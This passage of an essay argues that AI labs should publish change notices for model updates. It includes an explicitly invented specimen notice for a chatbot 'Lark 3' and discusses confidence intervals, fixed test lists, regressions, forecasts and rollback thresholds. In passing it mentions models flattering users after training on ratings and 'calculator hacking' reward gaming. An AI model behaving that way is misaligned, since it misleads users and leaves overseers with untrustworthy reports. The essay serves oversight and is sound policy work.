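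A record of a lab's intentions is still useful because it gives readers a definition to measure against. If a lab reports a fall in flattery, it could link the figure to the passage of the Spec that its grader used. Readers could then tell whether two figures use the same definition.

### A specimen notice

Suppose a lab tunes its chatbot, Lark 3, to give shorter and less flattering answers. The lab, the chatbot and every number in this notice are invented.

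| Item | Lark 3, version of 12 May (invented) |
|---|---|
| Replaces | Lark 3, version of 2 April |
| What changed | New training, with less weight on users' ratings and more on brevity. Same system prompt, tools and thinking time |
| Why | Users found answers too long, and staff found too much undeserved praise |
| How we tested | Both versions answered the same 4,000 recent conversations, in six languages, at the default setting. The same grader marked both |
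| Average length | 300 words before, 255 after (change: −16% to −14%) |
| Answers with undeserved praise | 8.0% before, 6.0% after (change: −2.8 to −1.2 points) |
| Needlessly harsh answers | 1.0% before, 1.3% after (change: −0.1 to +0.7 points) |
| Answers with a factual error | 5.0% before, 5.9% after (change: +0.2 to +1.6 points) |
| Known regressions | More factual errors, especially about doses of medicines |
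| Not tested | Conversations of more than 20 turns, uploaded files, the highest thinking setting |
| Forecast | Bad answers about self-harm: 4 in 100,000 (range 2 to 7), the same as now. We will publish the real rate on 12 July |
| When we will go back | If our monitor flags 60 or more such answers in the first million |
| Old version | Available until 12 August |

The ranges after each change are 95% intervals, which the lab can calculate from the answers whose verdict changed. In the test for undeserved praise, 180 answers improved and 100 got worse, so the rate of undeserved praise fell by 80 out of 4,000, or 2 percentage points. The standard error is about √(180 + 100)/4,000, or 0.42 points, which gives the range in the table.

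Users with different needs could judge the update from the same page. Someone who uses Lark mainly to improve their writing might welcome it, while someone who asks it about medicines would want to wait, since roughly one more answer in 110 now contains an error.

### Name, date and cause

A lab can publish each version's name and date with very little effort. Without them, two people who complain about the same model may be using different versions of it, as could happen with GPT-5.5 Instant in the summer of 2026. If the app showed the date of the version that produced each answer, users could include it in their complaints, and researchers could match the answer to test results for that version.

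The lab should also state in the notice whether it changed the training, the system prompt or the way it serves the model. ChatGPT users would then have known why GPT-5.2 Instant's tone shifted twice in early 2026. If OpenAI had given more detail in April 2025 and announced that it was now training GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings, readers would have had an obvious reason to check for flattery. A description of the change cannot reveal everything, though. OpenAI did not know that its Nerdy reward favoured goblins, so it could not have warned anyone.

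Labs can fairly treat the exact rewards, their weights and the training examples as trade secrets, since a lab may have spent a lot on experiments to find a combination that works. But trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the general kind of change. A competitor learns little from "less weight on users' ratings", and OpenAI disclosed the new reward in GPT-4o a week after the update.

SB 53 sensibly lets a developer remove trade secrets from its public report, provided it describes what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keeps the full text for five years. A change notice could follow the same rule with a line such as "We also changed one reward, which we are not describing because competitors could copy it."

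Details of a safeguard can help people get around it, so a lab can reasonably withhold the exact trigger. It can still tell users that the safeguard exists, which kinds of request it affects, and whether another model will answer instead. Anthropic switched to a visible safeguard for Claude Fable 5, which suggests that it did not need to keep it hidden.

### The same tests, before and after

Users need to know how a new version compares with the one it replaces. People who had used the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol could not learn this from OpenAI's accuracy figures for the August version. A lab can avoid this problem by always including the replaced version in its comparisons, along with any others it chooses.

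A lab should disclose the confidence interval for the difference between the two versions, along with the comparison itself. Suppose each version answers a separate set of 200 prompts, and 90% of its answers are acceptable. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −6 to +6 points. With 5,000 prompts each, it would run from about −1.2 to +1.2. The lab could truthfully report "no significant difference" in either case, but only the larger test would rule out a fall of 5 points.

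Publishing a score with every update gives a lab's staff a reason to raise that score, and they may do so by training the model on prompts similar to those in the test. The score would then improve more than the model does. A lab can limit this by drawing new conversations for each update and keeping them out of training. The comparison remains fair because both versions answer the same set. The lab doesn't have to publish the conversations, which may be private, as long as it publishes the grader's instructions.

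A lab's choice of which tests to report can mislead readers even if the model wasn't trained on them. If a lab runs 20 independent tests on an update that changed nothing, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The lab could then announce only the tests that showed a gain.

To prevent this, a lab should set its list of tests before it sees the results and use the same list for the next update. If it drops a test, it should say so in the notice. Readers of the August 2026 system card would then have learnt what happened to the sycophancy tests that OpenAI said it was adding in 2025.

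### Regressions and gaps

Labs should list regressions beside gains, and this is the disclosure with the clearest recent failure. OpenAI knew that GPT-6 Luna made more factual errors but reported this only in the addendum. Labs also have the most to lose from this disclosure, because a company that admits to more errors may get worse headlines than a competitor that never ran the test. That risk probably helps explain why release notes leave regressions out.

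Labs would be less deterred from reporting regressions if every lab had to do it, which is a reason to make reporting a shared rule rather than rely on each company's promises. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to explain known limitations, but its release notes have included few warnings since. A lab can also report that a new version is easier to jailbreak without explaining how to jailbreak it.

A list of what the lab did not test would have been even more useful in April 2025. If OpenAI had been required to disclose publicly that it had not tested for flattery, somebody might have questioned the omission.

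A lab can list the tests in its last notice, the main headings of its published rules for model behaviour, and the settings and products in which people will use the new version, then mark which ones its testing covered. It does not need to list everything it left out, which would be impossible. For the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the shorter list would have made clear that the scores for everyday behaviour came only from the lowest reasoning settings.

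Gaps in tests for misuse are riskier to disclose. If a lab publishes that it has not tested whether its model refuses requests about weapons in a particular language, attackers learn where to start. The lab could instead report these gaps confidentially to a regulator or an outside evaluator, much as California receives confidential summaries about internal use. This exception should stay narrow. It should not cover a lab's failure to check for flattery in long conversations, for example, because a user who talks to the chatbot every evening would want to know about that and the information doesn't help attackers.

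### Forecasts and conditions for going back

Williams and colleagues recommend that labs publish their predicted rates of misbehaviour in system cards, together with the later checks, which they treat as part of the method. After release, the lab checks whether any important kind of misbehaviour appeared that was missing from its list, whether each known kind became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones.

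A forecast is much more informative if the lab also publishes a date for checking it. Only the later check showed how wrong the GPT-5.4 forecast was about calculator hacking. A published date would also have given OpenAI a reason to keep its old graders running until it had checked its forecasts for GPT-5.5.

The lab should also warn users about what a forecast's range leaves out. Lark's range of 2 to 7 in 100,000, which would fit 12 flagged answers out of 300,000 in a simulation, allows only for chance in the sample. It doesn't include errors in the simulation itself, which have been much larger in some cases. The lab should therefore publish how far off its earlier forecasts were.

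Forecasts are the disclosure that labs can most reasonably decline to provide for small updates. Forecasting requires a very large number of recent conversations, which a new lab may not have. After a modest change, the old rate often predicts the new one as well as a simulation does. Forecasts are more reasonable to expect for major updates and for harms so serious that even a few cases matter.

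A lab can also disclose, with little effort, what results would make it go back to the old version. OpenAI has not said what result would have been bad enough for it to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o, so nobody can tell whether it acted as soon as it should have. A lab that states this condition before release cannot quietly lower its standards once the new version is popular.

The condition for returning to the earlier version has to allow for chance. If Lark's forecast is right, the monitor would flag about 40 answers about self-harm in the first million. The chance of reaching 60, the number at which the lab would go back, would be about 1 in 500, so the lab would rarely do so needlessly. If the real rate is twice the forecast, that chance rises to about 99%.

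If a lab publishes the number before release, people who dislike the update could deliberately provoke bad answers until the count reaches 60. To prevent this, the lab could give the number to an outside evaluator before release and publish it afterwards along with the count. Labs could also set simple conditions for things they did not mean to change. With a rule to investigate any unplanned change in thinking time, OpenAI might have caught its mistaken cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's Extended setting within a day.

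### Keeping the old version available

Access to the old version lets outsiders run their own tests, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-4 and Kempf and colleagues did with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Every other item in the notice comes from the lab's tests. If the notice gives the last date of access, outsiders know how long they have to test, and developers have time to repair software that depends on the old version's behavior.

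To keep old versions available, labs would have to reserve computer chips for models that few people use. Suppose an old version needs at least 200 chips, each costing $3 an hour (invented figures). Keeping it available for 90 days would cost about $1.3 million. A lab that updates its model every week would have about 13 old versions running at any time, costing about $68 million a year.

That is a lot to pay for occasional comparisons, so the objection is right about keeping every weekly version constantly available. But researchers rarely need an answer immediately. If the lab collected their prompts and loaded each old version for an hour a day to answer them, the cost would fall to around $3 million a year. Keeping only one version a month would reduce it further.

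Some old versions should not stay open to the public. Nobody would have benefited if the flattering GPT-4o had remained available to people in distress for another 90 days, but researchers could have learnt a lot from it. A lab could restrict such a version to researchers and explain why in the notice.

### Weekly updates and readers with little time

Cost is a weaker objection to the tests themselves. If an answer costs one cent, two versions can each respond to the same 4,000 conversations for a total of $80. Having a grading model check each of the 8,000 answers for 20 kinds of behaviour, at one cent per check, adds $1,600. With weekly updates, the total is less than $90,000 a year. People would still have to check the graders and read a sample of the answers, which would cost more than the computing, but a company with a billion weekly users can afford it.

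The concern that disclosure would delay fixes is harder to dismiss. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt to curb the flattery without waiting for a report, and users were better off for it. For an urgent repair, a lab could release the fix with one line stating its purpose and publish the full notice within a few days.

With each ordinary weekly update, a lab could reasonably publish the version, the reason for the change, the results of its fixed tests, any regressions and the gaps in its testing. It could keep forecasts for larger changes. The lab should use test results rather than its own intentions to judge which changes are small, since OpenAI wrongly expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle. If no measure has moved by more than its margin of error, and the margins are narrow, the disclosure can be two lines and a link.

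Short notices also address the concern that people will stop reading. Most users will never open a table like Lark's, but they might read one sentence in the app: "Answers are about 15% shorter and less flattering, but slightly more of them contain factual errors." OpenAI's short note on GPT-6 Luna could have included a sentence like that.

Developers, doctors and journalists could still read the table and warn others about the parts that matter to them. People learnt about the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 this way.
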